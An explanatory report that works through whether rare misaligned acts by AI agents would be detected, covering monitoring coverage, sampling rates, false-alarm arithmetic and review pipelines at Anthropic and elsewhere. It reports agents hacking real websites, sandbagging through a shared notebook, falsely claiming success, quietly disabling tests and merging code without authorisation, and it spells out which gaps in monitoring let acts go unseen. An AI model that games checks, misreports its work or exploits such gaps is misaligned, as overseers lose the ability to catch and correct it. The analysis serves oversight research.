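# Monitoring coverage, false alarms and whether a rare misaligned act by an AI would be noticed

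## The argument that many copies would give misalignment away

Companies that build large AI models run many copies of each one at once. One copy may be repairing a bank's software while another summarises a court judgment. A copy working on one conversation or task is an *instance*, and the whole record of its work is a *session*. Many instances now work as agents that run commands, edit files and send messages, sometimes for hours and with little human attention, so they can do damage directly.

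AI agents sometimes act against the wishes of their developer or user, often because of an honest mistake or a lack of ability. When neither is the cause, the action is a *misaligned act*. An agent commits one if it deletes a log to hide a forbidden shortcut, but not if it deletes the wrong file through confusion. People most fear misaligned acts that nobody could reverse, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control.

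According to the *early-exposure argument*, if a model has some tendency to act against its developers and they run millions of copies of it, some copy should act too early, over something small, and give the rest away. The developers would then have a warning while they could still retrain the model or switch it off. If the argument is right, developers can learn about misalignment the way engineers learn about most faults, from failures they survive, but if it is wrong, the first failure anyone sees may be beyond repair.

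### Counting the acts

The arithmetic is short. Let N be the number of sessions and p the chance that any one of them contains a misaligned act. The expected number of acts is N × p. If the sessions are independent of one another, the chance that none of them contains an act is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the running example, where the developer and all the figures are invented, a model handles 10 million sessions a week and commits an average of one misaligned act per million sessions. The developer should expect 10 acts a week and 520 a year, and the chance of a week without any is about 1 in 22,000. If the acts were a thousand times rarer, there would still be a 41% chance of at least one within a year.

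A rate of one per million is plausible. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure of the same order. The company's monitoring found the model breaking rules to get past an obstacle, and also being dishonest about this or trying to make it harder to notice, in fewer than two per million completions (0.0002%). A completion is a single response, and a session usually contains many. The figure includes only the cases that the monitoring detected.

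The trouble with N × p is that it counts acts whether or not anyone notices them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives an example in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back and look. The large number of runs did produce the rare acts, as the argument predicts, but nobody noticed them for some time.

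### From an act to a changed mind

No developer has people read every record of an AI's work, so the first reader is usually a *monitor*, a program (most often another AI model) that goes through the records and marks the suspicious ones. The mark is called a *flag*. Much of this is offline monitoring, which means that the monitor reads the record after the instance has acted. Five things have to happen for a misaligned act to provide the warning that the early-exposure argument relies on.

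1. The act falls within activity that a monitor or a person reviews. The share of activity under review is the *coverage*, 25% in the running example.
2. The monitor flags the session. In the running example it flags 80% of the misaligned acts within its coverage.
3. A human reads the flagged session. The invented developer's staff read 50 a week.
4. The reader recognises the act for what it is, with a chance of 50%.
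5. The finding changes what the developer believes about the model.

The chance that a given act gets all the way is a product of conditional probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded:

q = P(reviewed) × P(flagged | reviewed) × P(read | flagged) × P(recognised | read) × P(changes conclusions | recognised).

On average, 2.5 of the ten weekly acts fall within coverage, and the monitor flags two of those. It also flags a great many harmless sessions, so the two may not be among the fifty that the readers review. User complaints or visible damage can also reveal an act, but developers can plan on monitoring and review.

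A small q is not fatal to the argument. To get the chance that at least one act makes it through, put p × q in the place of p:

1 − (1 − pq)^N.

If q is 1%, any particular act escapes notice 99 times in 100. Yet out of 520 acts a year, the developer should expect to notice about five, and the chance of noticing at least one is above 99%. If q is 0.1%, that chance falls to 41%. A low q can therefore be enough for a developer who only wants to learn that the model is misaligned, provided that the acts are numerous and none of the missed ones is a disaster. A developer who needs to stop one particular act, however, needs a q close to 100%. Anthropic accordingly calls after-the-fact monitoring an unsuitable safeguard against irreversible actions.

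However, the formula overstates how much repetition helps with the last two steps, because it treats each act as an independent chance. A reader who takes one act for a software bug will probably take the next one for a bug as well, and people's conclusions can repeat in the same way. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines AI companies responding to an AI-assisted pandemic with a plea to let them build better pandemic-defence AI faster. If people are disposed to draw that lesson, further acts of the same kind will do little to change their conclusion.

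### Anthropic's version

In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic described a tidy scheme for showing that a model is safe. One part of it was the claim that even if a model tried to commit catastrophic sabotage, the company would notice and intervene before anything too bad happened. He said that in practice the scheme did not quite work with current models.

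The *Alignment Risk Update* contains a more careful version of this argument. Anthropic's best guess is that its monitors would flag most kinds of misaligned session they see, that Mythos Preview could not reliably exploit the monitors' weak spots, and that if the model attacked once, it would probably attack several times. An attack here is an attempt at one of the routes to serious harm that the company lists. The last guess depends on treating the model's decisions at each good opportunity to attack as "roughly independent", and a footnote gives the mathematics.

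Suppose that the model has n good opportunities and attacks at each with probability p. The awkward case for the developer is exactly one attack, because then the monitors get only one chance. Its probability is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), which is greatest when p = 1/n. For large n the greatest value is 1/e, about 37%. So even if the model hit on the ideal rate, it would attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time. (The formula printed in the footnote lacks a "1 −", but the 63% is right.)

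The 63% figure is correct but less reassuring than it looks, because it combines a 37% chance of no attack with only a 26% chance of two or more. If such a model attacks at all, there is a 58% chance that it attacks exactly once. Once a model has attacked, a total of two or more attacks is more likely than not only if the expected number is above roughly 1.26. The running example, at ten a week, is well above that. If the expected number is well below one, the first attack would most likely be the only one. Anthropic adds that a real model would be unlikely to tune its rate perfectly. That is true, but a rate that is too low raises the chance of no attacks without raising the chance of several.

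Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which covers the newer Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", presents the argument as Claim 5.1, now in four steps. A model that took harmful actions would probably try repeatedly, and many of its attempts would fall within activity that Anthropic monitors. The company would probably detect at least one attempt, and would then probably manage to limit the harm.

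The claim covers only harm that people can still reverse, from use inside Anthropic. It excludes diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks, and unknown misalignment that affects a broad range of the model's work. For the latter, Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely". The claim is suitably framed for the cases it does cover, since it requires only at least one detection in many tries. But its third link uses "detect" to cover flagging, reading and recognising, which can fail for quite different reasons. Mowshowitz objects to this link, arguing that Anthropic already detects some kinds of misalignment and tolerates them. He also doubts that the dangerous kind would show up as something distinct.

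The second link also assumes that misaligned acts are no more likely where monitoring is absent. Anthropic conceded in April that an AI with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. It judged that Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them, so it treated them as close to a fixed reduction in the share of acts that the monitors catch. For a model that did know the gaps, multiplying by coverage would give the wrong answer.

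### Copies are not independent

The formulas above treat sessions as independent, like separate throws of a die, which is a poor fit for copies of one model. Copies share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. They therefore tend to do much the same thing in the same situation, and differ mostly in the situations they face.

Misaligned acts cluster in particular kinds of task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran a single hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with the normal safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. According to the security blogger at ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ten of the runs led to autonomous action against real targets, and 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, Mythos 5. That is about one run in twelve, far more than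 one in a million, but on only one kind of task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this happens because tests of hacking ability push a model towards persistence and creative ways around obstacles. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* admits that the company's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Someone who samples from all of a model's work can easily miss a high rate on one kind of task.

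Bunching can change the chance of seeing any misaligned acts even when the expected number of acts stays the same. With 25% coverage, if the ten weekly acts in the running example are scattered at random, the chance that at least one falls within reviewed activity is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. If all ten come from one customer's unusual set-up, which the developer reviews either in full or not at all, the chance drops to 25%. The expected number of reviewed acts is 2.5 in both cases.

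The acts may also never happen. Suppose a developer is 99% confident that a model has no misaligned tendency, and assigns the remaining 1% to a tendency that appears in one session out of every 10,000. The average is again one per million, and the expected number of acts is again ten a week. But there is a 99% chance of no acts and a 1% chance of about a thousand a week. This is consistent with the early-exposure argument, since a thousand acts are easier to notice than ten. However, the same value of p can describe either a tendency that exists but rarely appears or one that may not exist at all.

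Instances can also influence each other. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the site yage.ai, retells a case from Anthropic's August report. Several Claude agents shared a notebook while they searched for training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned. One agent with misgivings about the task stopped looking for new techniques, kept polishing old ones, and recorded its decision in the notebook. Later agents did the same. The automated scores looked normal throughout, but after three days someone thought progress was slow, opened the notebook and found the explanation.

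Anthropic had argued in April that this kind of spread tends to help the developer. Instances communicate mostly through text that monitors or employees can read, so if something that causes misalignment reached hundreds of instances over a few days, some human would probably come across it. The notebook case partly fits this. A person did find the written refusal, but it took three days even though the agents weren't hiding their decision.

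### Whether a misaligned system would wait

Of the ways the copies' behaviour could be dependent, a shared disposition to hold back would weaken the argument most. The LessWrong post *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that if the first advanced AI system is deceptive and its developers miss this in training, the other systems in use will probably be deceptive too, because they will be similar to it. They could easily coordinate, turn on people at the same moment, and make sure that nobody could recover. A "warning shot", a lesser failure that alerts people beforehand, would then be unlikely. One commenter replied that this presupposes a sudden jump, in which the AI systems as a group go from barely managing any deception to carrying out a coordinated revolt, with no clumsy stage in between. The commenter agreed that this would mean fewer warning shots, but saw no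 reason why similarity should cause such a jump.

Mowshowitz describes how the same lack of warning could arise without a jump in ability. A system attempts something only if it might work and is worth the risk, or if the system isn't clever enough to see otherwise. As models come to understand the consequences of getting caught, they may leave an ability unused long after they acquire it, and then begin to use it. He points out that people behave this way too when being caught once would show everyone who they are. If he is right, p is close to zero for small acts and rises when the stakes and the odds are right. Running more sessions would not make up for this, because the small acts were supposed to be the warning.

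Anthropic accepts that a model might decide it "cannot afford to risk getting caught" and then do nothing misaligned, or do only what would go unnoticed for months. Its clean record would then not be sufficient evidence of alignment. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview. It argues that those models are too bad at concealment to have settled on such a strategy without some visible failure along the way.

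This reply has some force, because a model that means to wait has to wait in every session. Let s be the chance that an instance slips in a given session, for instance by misjudging its moment or writing out its plan where a monitor can read it. The running example has 520 million sessions a year. For even odds of a year without a slip, s would have to be about 1.3 in a billion, and it is hard to think of anything that current models do so reliably. But a slip, like an attack, has to pass through the same five steps before anyone notices it. And if the model never considers acting against its developers until it meets some particular opportunity, only the sessions that contain that opportunity count towards N, and there may be very few of them.

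## How much AI activity is reviewed

No overall figure exists for the share of AI activity that anyone reviews, whether measured in instance-hours, sessions or any other unit. This is true even though coverage, the first of the five steps, looks like the easiest to quantify. Anthropic has published sampling rates for its own internal traffic, and OpenAI has published some information about its monitoring. For other AI activity, there is only fragmentary information about how much is reviewed.

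### Recorded, screened and read

People call a session "reviewed" when a developer has only stored its record, when a monitor has screened the record, or when a person has read it. The shares of sessions stored, screened and read are very different.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched for more cases like those in which its models had hacked real websites during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search covered about 481 million stored transcripts from tests, training and other work. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then examined more closely. Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else as bad.

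One of those four incidents dated from January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, about seven months later. It could find the incident only because it had kept the record. Stored records let developers screen old sessions for things they hadn't thought of at the time, though storage by itself doesn't alert anyone to a problem.

Monitors screen for specific things. A scan for web addresses, for example, will miss an agent that falsifies a test result without going online. A claim that all traffic of some kind is screened therefore means little without knowing what the monitor looks for and how much of the record it reads.

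### Hours, sessions, tokens and tool calls

The share of activity reviewed also depends on the unit used to measure activity. Suppose a developer handles 1,000 sessions in a day. Of these, 900 are chats that each last one minute and use 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The other 100 are agent tasks that each last two hours and use 500,000 tokens. Each agent task also includes 200 tool calls, which are requests from the model for a program to do something, such as run a command or edit a file.

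If a monitor reads all the agent tasks and none of the chats, it covers 10% of the sessions, 93% of the hours, 97% of the tokens and 100% of the tool calls. The developer could truthfully publish any of these figures as its coverage. If the monitor instead reads ten tool calls from each agent task, it checks part of every task but only 5% of the tool calls.

Sessions are harder to count when agents start other agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes agents that delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents. What the user sees as one job is dozens of sessions by the definition used here, and a monitor might read only the main agent's record.

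The best unit for measuring AI activity depends on the question. Tool calls come closest to counting the opportunities for direct damage, because an agent mostly acts on the world through them. Hours are a poor guide to those opportunities, since an agent may spend an hour waiting for a test to finish. But with hours, one can compare AI work with human work and see how little of the AI work people could ever read.

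### Sampling inside Anthropic

The most detailed published figures are in an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026. Anthropic ran two offline monitors on its internal traffic. One used Claude Opus 4.6 and read only the responses in that traffic, while the other used Opus 4.8 and also read the prompts. ai.rud.is lists the rates as follows.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
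|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended thinking, from common agent software | Response only | All |
| Responses with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02%, not consistently |

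Extended thinking is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The highest rate in the table is 5,000 times the lowest, so an average over all the traffic would be a poor guide to the rate in any one part. Only the monitor that reads less does full screening. Without the prompt, a monitor may detect that an agent deleted a directory but not whether the user asked for the deletion.

About half of the tokens from agent software reach the second monitor at some point, which is more than any of its sampling rates. This is probably because the software usually sends the model the history of the task so far at each step. A monitor that reads the prompt of one sampled call therefore also reads the earlier steps.

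After further filtering, people read about 50 records a week. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of data that Anthropic published in September, about 30,000 agents were active at the same time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone. If that number held all week, it would come to about 5 million instance-hours. Even if each of the 50 records covered ten hours of work, people would be reading 500 hours, or one in 10,000. This estimate is rough, since the number of agents must vary and the records may be much shorter. It also doesn't measure how well the monitors choose the records.

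### How the coverage changed in 2026

Anthropic's monitoring coverage grew during the year. Its *Risk Report* of February 2026 describes automatic offline monitoring of internal use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The report also counts informal monitoring, meaning what employees notice in the course of their work. The *Alignment Risk Update* of April acknowledged errors in Anthropic's monitoring processes and said the company hoped to improve the coverage of internal monitoring. The August report gave the rates above and acknowledged that monitoring still did not cover all use of agents.

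On 31 August, Anthropic conceded that its work on monitoring had missed evaluations (the tests that developers and outside partners run on models), especially those run by third parties. The company had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to ai.rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. One incident from April went undetected for roughly three months, which Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained about in a letter to the company.

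In the same statement, Anthropic said that it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", meaning most of the remaining internal work by agents running on its most advanced models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The extension was real, although "most" doesn't specify what percentage of this work is monitored.

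In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measures that other companies could publish too, including how well a company oversees the agents on its own systems. Park reports that in August, 100% of the actions taken by agents on Anthropic's systems passed through a monitor. Anthropic blocked 0.002% of these actions, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

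The 100% figure and the sampling rates can both be true. The August report, as Mowshowitz notes, describes the position up to 15 July, which was before the extension. The two sets of figures may also describe different checks. Blocking an action requires a check before it happens, while the sampling rates are for monitors that review the record later. A company can run a quick check on every action and a slower, more thorough one on a small sample. The 100% covers only what agents do on Anthropic's systems, which leaves out most of the work they do for customers.

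People did about 50 reviews a week in both sets of figures. Wider screening gives the monitors more to find, but people apparently read no more than before.

Outsiders have done little to check these numbers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes state that they relied on the report alone and call their review "relatively lightweight". According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee had earlier spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new weaknesses. This was a useful test, but it did not check how much traffic the monitoring covers. Anthropic now plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations verify such figures, with access like that of its own risk teams.

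### What other companies disclose

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reports in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that, as far as its researchers know, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring. It recommends that companies state what fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment.

It is right to ask for a breakdown by deployment, because a single company-wide percentage could obscure a difference like the one between full screening and 0.02%. It would also help to know the unit and whether the monitor reads the prompt.

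For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public details of how they used and monitored AI internally. This let METR, an outside organisation, compare the four large developers to some extent, but the public cannot make the same comparison.

### What a sampling rate catches

Low sampling rates are much worse for brief acts than for long ones. Suppose that a monitor picks a fraction f of the steps in a session at random, and that a misaligned act is visible in k of them. The chance that the monitor picks at least one of those steps is

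1 − (1 − f)^k.

The table applies this to the partial rates at Anthropic. The last column gives the number of visible steps needed for at least a 50% chance.

| Share of steps sampled | Act visible in 1 step | In 10 steps | In 100 steps | Steps for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 14 |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 347 |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 3,466 |

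A monitor that reviews 25% of AI activity will probably read some part of any act that takes more than a couple of steps, but at 0.2% it will probably miss even a 100-step act.

In the table, each step can be read only once. If the monitor also reads prompts, an early step may reappear in the prompt of every later call. An act visible in a single step, with 99 calls after it, then has the table's 18% chance of being read instead of 0.2%. This works only while the software keeps the full history in the prompt, and it doesn't help with an act in the last step of a session.

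A developer could instead put the same effort into reading 0.2% of sessions from beginning to end. The chance of picking up an act would then be 0.2% no matter how many steps it took. For long acts this is far lower than the 18% from sampling steps, which spreads the reading over more acts. However, the monitor would see the whole act, whereas one step out of a hundred may look innocent.

The running example assumes that the monitor reads whole sessions. At 25% coverage, 2.5 acts a week fall in monitored sessions, or 130 a year. At 0.2% coverage, the total would be about one a year, with a 35% chance of none in a given year. At 0.02%, it would be about one every ten years. The early-exposure argument easily holds at 25% coverage, but at the lowest rates, monitored sessions may contain none of a year's 520 acts.

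These calculations assume that acts fall at random between watched and unwatched activity, and they need not.

### Customers and open models

A developer can choose to review AI activity inside its own company, but it has less information about customers' use and less freedom to review it. In its February report, Anthropic said that it knew less about how others use its models than about its own use, but expected substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6 by the public, major governments and large technology companies, including rival AI developers. Its safeguards included ways for outside users to report problems, which depend on somebody noticing a problem first.

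Anthropic's claims about risk reflect this difference. In August it argued that it would probably limit the harm in time, but this argument applies only to internal use. For external use, Anthropic called mitigation only "somewhat likely", though it also considered catastrophic harm less likely to arise there.

Anthropic screens customer traffic on its generally released models with classifiers, which are programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited hacking in real time. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop people from misusing the model. They might also stop an agent that started hacking on its own initiative, but they wouldn't detect an agent that hid a failed test from its user, because that involves no hacking.

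Developers also study samples of customers' sessions for research. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, using a method designed to protect their privacy. The sample averaged fewer than two sessions per person over seven months, while users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The study examined how people work with the agent, not whether it misbehaved. In separate research on agents' autonomy, Anthropic looked at nearly a million tool calls made through its public API but could not piece them together into whole sessions. An act that looks wrong only in light of an earlier step would be very hard to spot in such data.

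Some customers have contracts under which Anthropic keeps no data. A program can still check each request as it passes, but nobody can review it later, so a search like the one that found the January incident would be impossible. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days for its most capable models, including for these customers, because some attacks look harmless one request at a time. The company has seen attackers use stolen accounts against their owners, and it caught several only by looking across many requests.

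The same reasoning applies to misaligned acts that unfold over several sessions. But 30 days is short compared with the seven months that the January incident went unnoticed, and customers have good reasons not to want an AI company to store their work. Monitoring more of customers' use would reduce their privacy, which is mostly not a concern when a developer monitors its own agents.

Monitoring is easier to require of partners that test models for a developer. Since the summer's incidents, Anthropic has asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity continuously. If the model goes outside the agreed limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the test. This is practical because these partners are few and depend on Anthropic for access.

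With openly released models, the developer has no such influence. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers, and the developer receives no records unless the user sends them. Whoever runs the model may monitor it thoroughly or not at all. In the opinion of ai.rud.is, one such model, GLM 5.3, is about as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. Nobody has a complete count of how many copies of open models are running or for how long. An overall coverage figure would therefore be missing both the number of hours reviewed and the total number of hours run.

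### Users as reviewers

Users are in some ways better reviewers of their agents than any monitor, because they know what they asked for and often notice when the result is wrong. If they looked at everything their agents did, coverage would be close to complete even where the developer sees nothing.

Users don't review everything an AI agent does. Claude Code can ask for approval before it acts, or the user can let it approve all its actions automatically. Anthropic found that new users chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% as they gained experience. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.) Experienced users seem to stop checking each action in advance and instead step in when something looks wrong.

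This may be a sensible way for users to direct their attention, but neither figure measures how much of the AI's activity people review. A person can approve an action without reading it. A user who interrupts was paying attention, but may only have wanted to add a detail. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the user may have followed every step or been away from the screen.

Claude Code also pauses to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. These pauses help when the agent is unsure, but they are less useful against misaligned acts, because an agent that intends to get around its user's wishes has no reason to ask.

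Users will probably notice missing files, but not a change to a system they never open or something a sub-agent did on the way to a correct answer. A user who notices damage and repairs it without telling the developer has reviewed the act, but the developer gets no warning about the model.

### Eleven months without the filters

The published figures depend on the developer knowing which of its monitoring systems are switched on. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had not known this for one large body of traffic.

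The traffic came from contractors whom outside vendors hired to talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback on the answers. In May 2025 Anthropic began to release models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that those classifiers did not work on any contractor traffic until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

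The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have caught, so suspicious conversations did not appear in the system that reviewers relied on. An empty log could have meant either that nobody was asking about biological weapons or that no conversations were being checked.

The transcripts had survived, so Anthropic could screen them afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message that people had sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same system. All but 62 of the others came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations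 could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. The later review supports this, but it is weaker evidence than working safeguards would have provided. It relied on one model to judge what was high risk, people read only 92 transcripts, and it came too late to block anything.

The classifiers were meant to catch misuse by people, not misaligned acts by the model. But a monitor for misaligned acts can fail in the same way, and a coverage figure based on the company's plans would not reveal the failure. Anthropic published its February report while the gap was still open. It later acknowledged that the report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so even a careful check of every system on the report's list would have missed them. The company has since corrected its February rating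 of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

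## False alarms when the act sought is rare

A misaligned act can go unnoticed even when a monitor reads the whole session, because the monitor also flags harmless sessions. If misaligned acts are rare enough, almost all the flags from a monitor that is right 99.9% of the time will be false alarms. The people who review the flags may then never get to the few that are real.

### From recall to precision

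A monitor's *recall*, r, is the share of misaligned acts in the monitored activity that it flags. Its *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Its *precision* is the probability that a flagged session contains a misaligned act. Precision depends on r, f and the *base rate*, b, which is how common the acts are among all sessions.

Suppose that the monitor reads M sessions. Then M × b of them contain an act, and it flags M × b × r of those. The other M × (1 − b) are harmless, and it flags M × (1 − b) × f of them. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, and M cancels out:

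precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of a flag given an act into the chance of an act given a flag. The rule is easier to use with odds, because a flag multiplies the odds that a session contains an act by r/f. In the running example, r/f is 0.8/0.001, or 800. The odds start at 1 to 1,000,000, so a flag raises them to only 1 to 1,250.

Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen made this point about psychological tests in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores* (1955). In one of their examples, a questionnaire flagged 55% of the army recruits who would adjust badly and 19% of those who would adjust well. Only about 5% of recruits adjusted badly, so just 13% of the men it flagged would have adjusted badly. Passing every recruit would have been right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for following the questionnaire.

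Stefan Axelsson applied the argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a system that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. If two-thirds of alarms are to be real, even a detector that catches every intrusion can flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records. Axelsson concluded that such systems are limited mainly by how well they suppress false alarms, rather than how well they recognise intrusions. Misaligned acts in the running example are 20 times rarer than his intrusion records.

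### Fifty readings a week

The invented developer's monitor reads 2.5 million sessions a week, which contain an average of 2.5 misaligned acts. It flags two of the acts and about 2,500 harmless sessions, so its precision is about 0.08%.

If the staff pick 50 flags at random, they read 2% of all flags. They will see a particular act only if it falls within coverage (25%), draws a flag (80%) and is among the 50 (2%). The chance of all three is about 0.4%, so a developer who needed to catch that act would almost certainly miss it.

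But there are 520 acts in a year, so the chance that the staff read at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.004)^520, or about 88%. On average they would read two, among 2,600 records. If a reader has only a 50% chance of recognising an act, the chance of recognising at least one in the year falls to about 65%.

The table compares this with two improvements, and with a developer that has enough staff to read every flag.

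| | Flags a week | One particular act gets read | Acts read in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2,502 | 0.4% | 2 |
| False-positive rate ten times lower (0.01%) | 252 | 4% | 21 |
| Ranking that puts half of the true flags in the top 50 | 2,502 | 10% | 52 |
| Staff read every flag | 2,502 | 20% | 104 |

With a tenfold lower false-positive rate, precision is still only 0.8%, but the staff now read about 21 acts a year, and the chance that they read none is negligible. The monitor can therefore meet every requirement of the early-exposure argument with very poor precision. Even if the staff read every flag, the chance that they read any particular act is at most 20%, because the other 80% of acts either fall outside coverage or draw no flag.

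Ranking does better than the lower false-positive rate in the table, but it could consistently miss some kinds of act. When staff choose flags at random, each flagged act has a separate 2% chance of being read, so repeated acts are more likely to be caught at least once. With ranking, similar acts tend to get similar ranks, so "half of the true flags" might mean that some kinds of act always come near the top and others never do. A model that commits only one of the low-ranked kinds could then do so 520 times a year without anyone reading any of the cases.

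One precaution is to pick some of the flags to read at random. If the staff read the top 40 flags and ten random ones from the rest, they have about a one in three chance each year of reading at least one act of a kind that the ranking always puts at the bottom. They lose little coverage of the top of the list.

A large AI company could also afford to hire enough people to read all 2,502 flags, despite the low precision. At 15 minutes a record, that takes about 16 full-time staff. Keeping them alert would be harder, since each would see a real act only about once every eight weeks. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that users' approval of commands in Claude Code was a weak check even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and users stop being careful.

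### Which acts count as rare

Some misaligned acts are not rare. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. Zhang found severe cases of misrepresenting success in around 2% of sessions and severe cases of evading monitoring in another 2% or so. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

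The monitor from the running example would have a precision of 94% at a base rate of 2%, with the same recall and false-positive rate. The false-alarm problem therefore comes from the rarity of the act sought, and a monitor that is excellent for a more common kind of act can be nearly useless for a rare one.

Common misbehaviour also makes rare misbehaviour harder to find. Suppose that the AI misrepresents its success in 2% of the 2.5 million monitored sessions, and that the monitor flags 80% of these as well. That adds 40,000 flags a week. Almost every flag would then be correct, but a developer that reads 50 at random would have only about a 0.02% chance of reading about a particular rare act, down from 0.4%.

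Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026 with the system that checks its training environments (the tasks on which a model practises). A person had to judge every flagged environment, and real defects began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. When it paused changes and reviewed the whole set, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

Published precision figures also depend on how common the act is. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study of AI models that searched agents' logs for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). GPT-5 caught about 98% of it, though it missed some subtle cases. It raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. If reward hacking had been a thousand times rarer, the same auditor would have made at most two real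 catches for every 3,000 false alarms, which is close to the running example.

### How a real pipeline cuts the load

A company with thousands of flags can use further checks to choose which 50 a person reads. Anthropic puts several steps between the first monitor and the human reader, and described them in February and again in April.

In February, the first step was a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5. For more than 90% of employees, it ran on at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced. The monitor produced on the order of 10,000 positives a week. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then removed common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool condensed what was left. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

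By April, the first stage of Anthropic's monitoring used a response-only monitor and a fuller one that also reads prompts. Everything the response-only monitor flagged went on to the fuller one. Second-stage filters then removed common false alarms, and a summarising tool picked out the actions that looked most concerning so that people could start with those.

| | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
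| First-stage flags | About 10,000 a week | 1.2% of monitored traffic for the response-only monitor, 1% for the other |
| Second-stage filter | Share removed not published | Removed 95% of flags from the monitor that reads prompts |
| Full records that people read | About 20 a week | About 50 a week |

The August figure is again about 50 records a week, according to ai.rud.is. It can't be divided by the 10,000 flags to show that people read one flag in 200, because the flags were counted at the start of the February system and the records at the end of a later, larger one. Within February alone, the ratio was about one in 500, though this is rough because one long transcript can produce several positives and the researcher also saw summaries of others.

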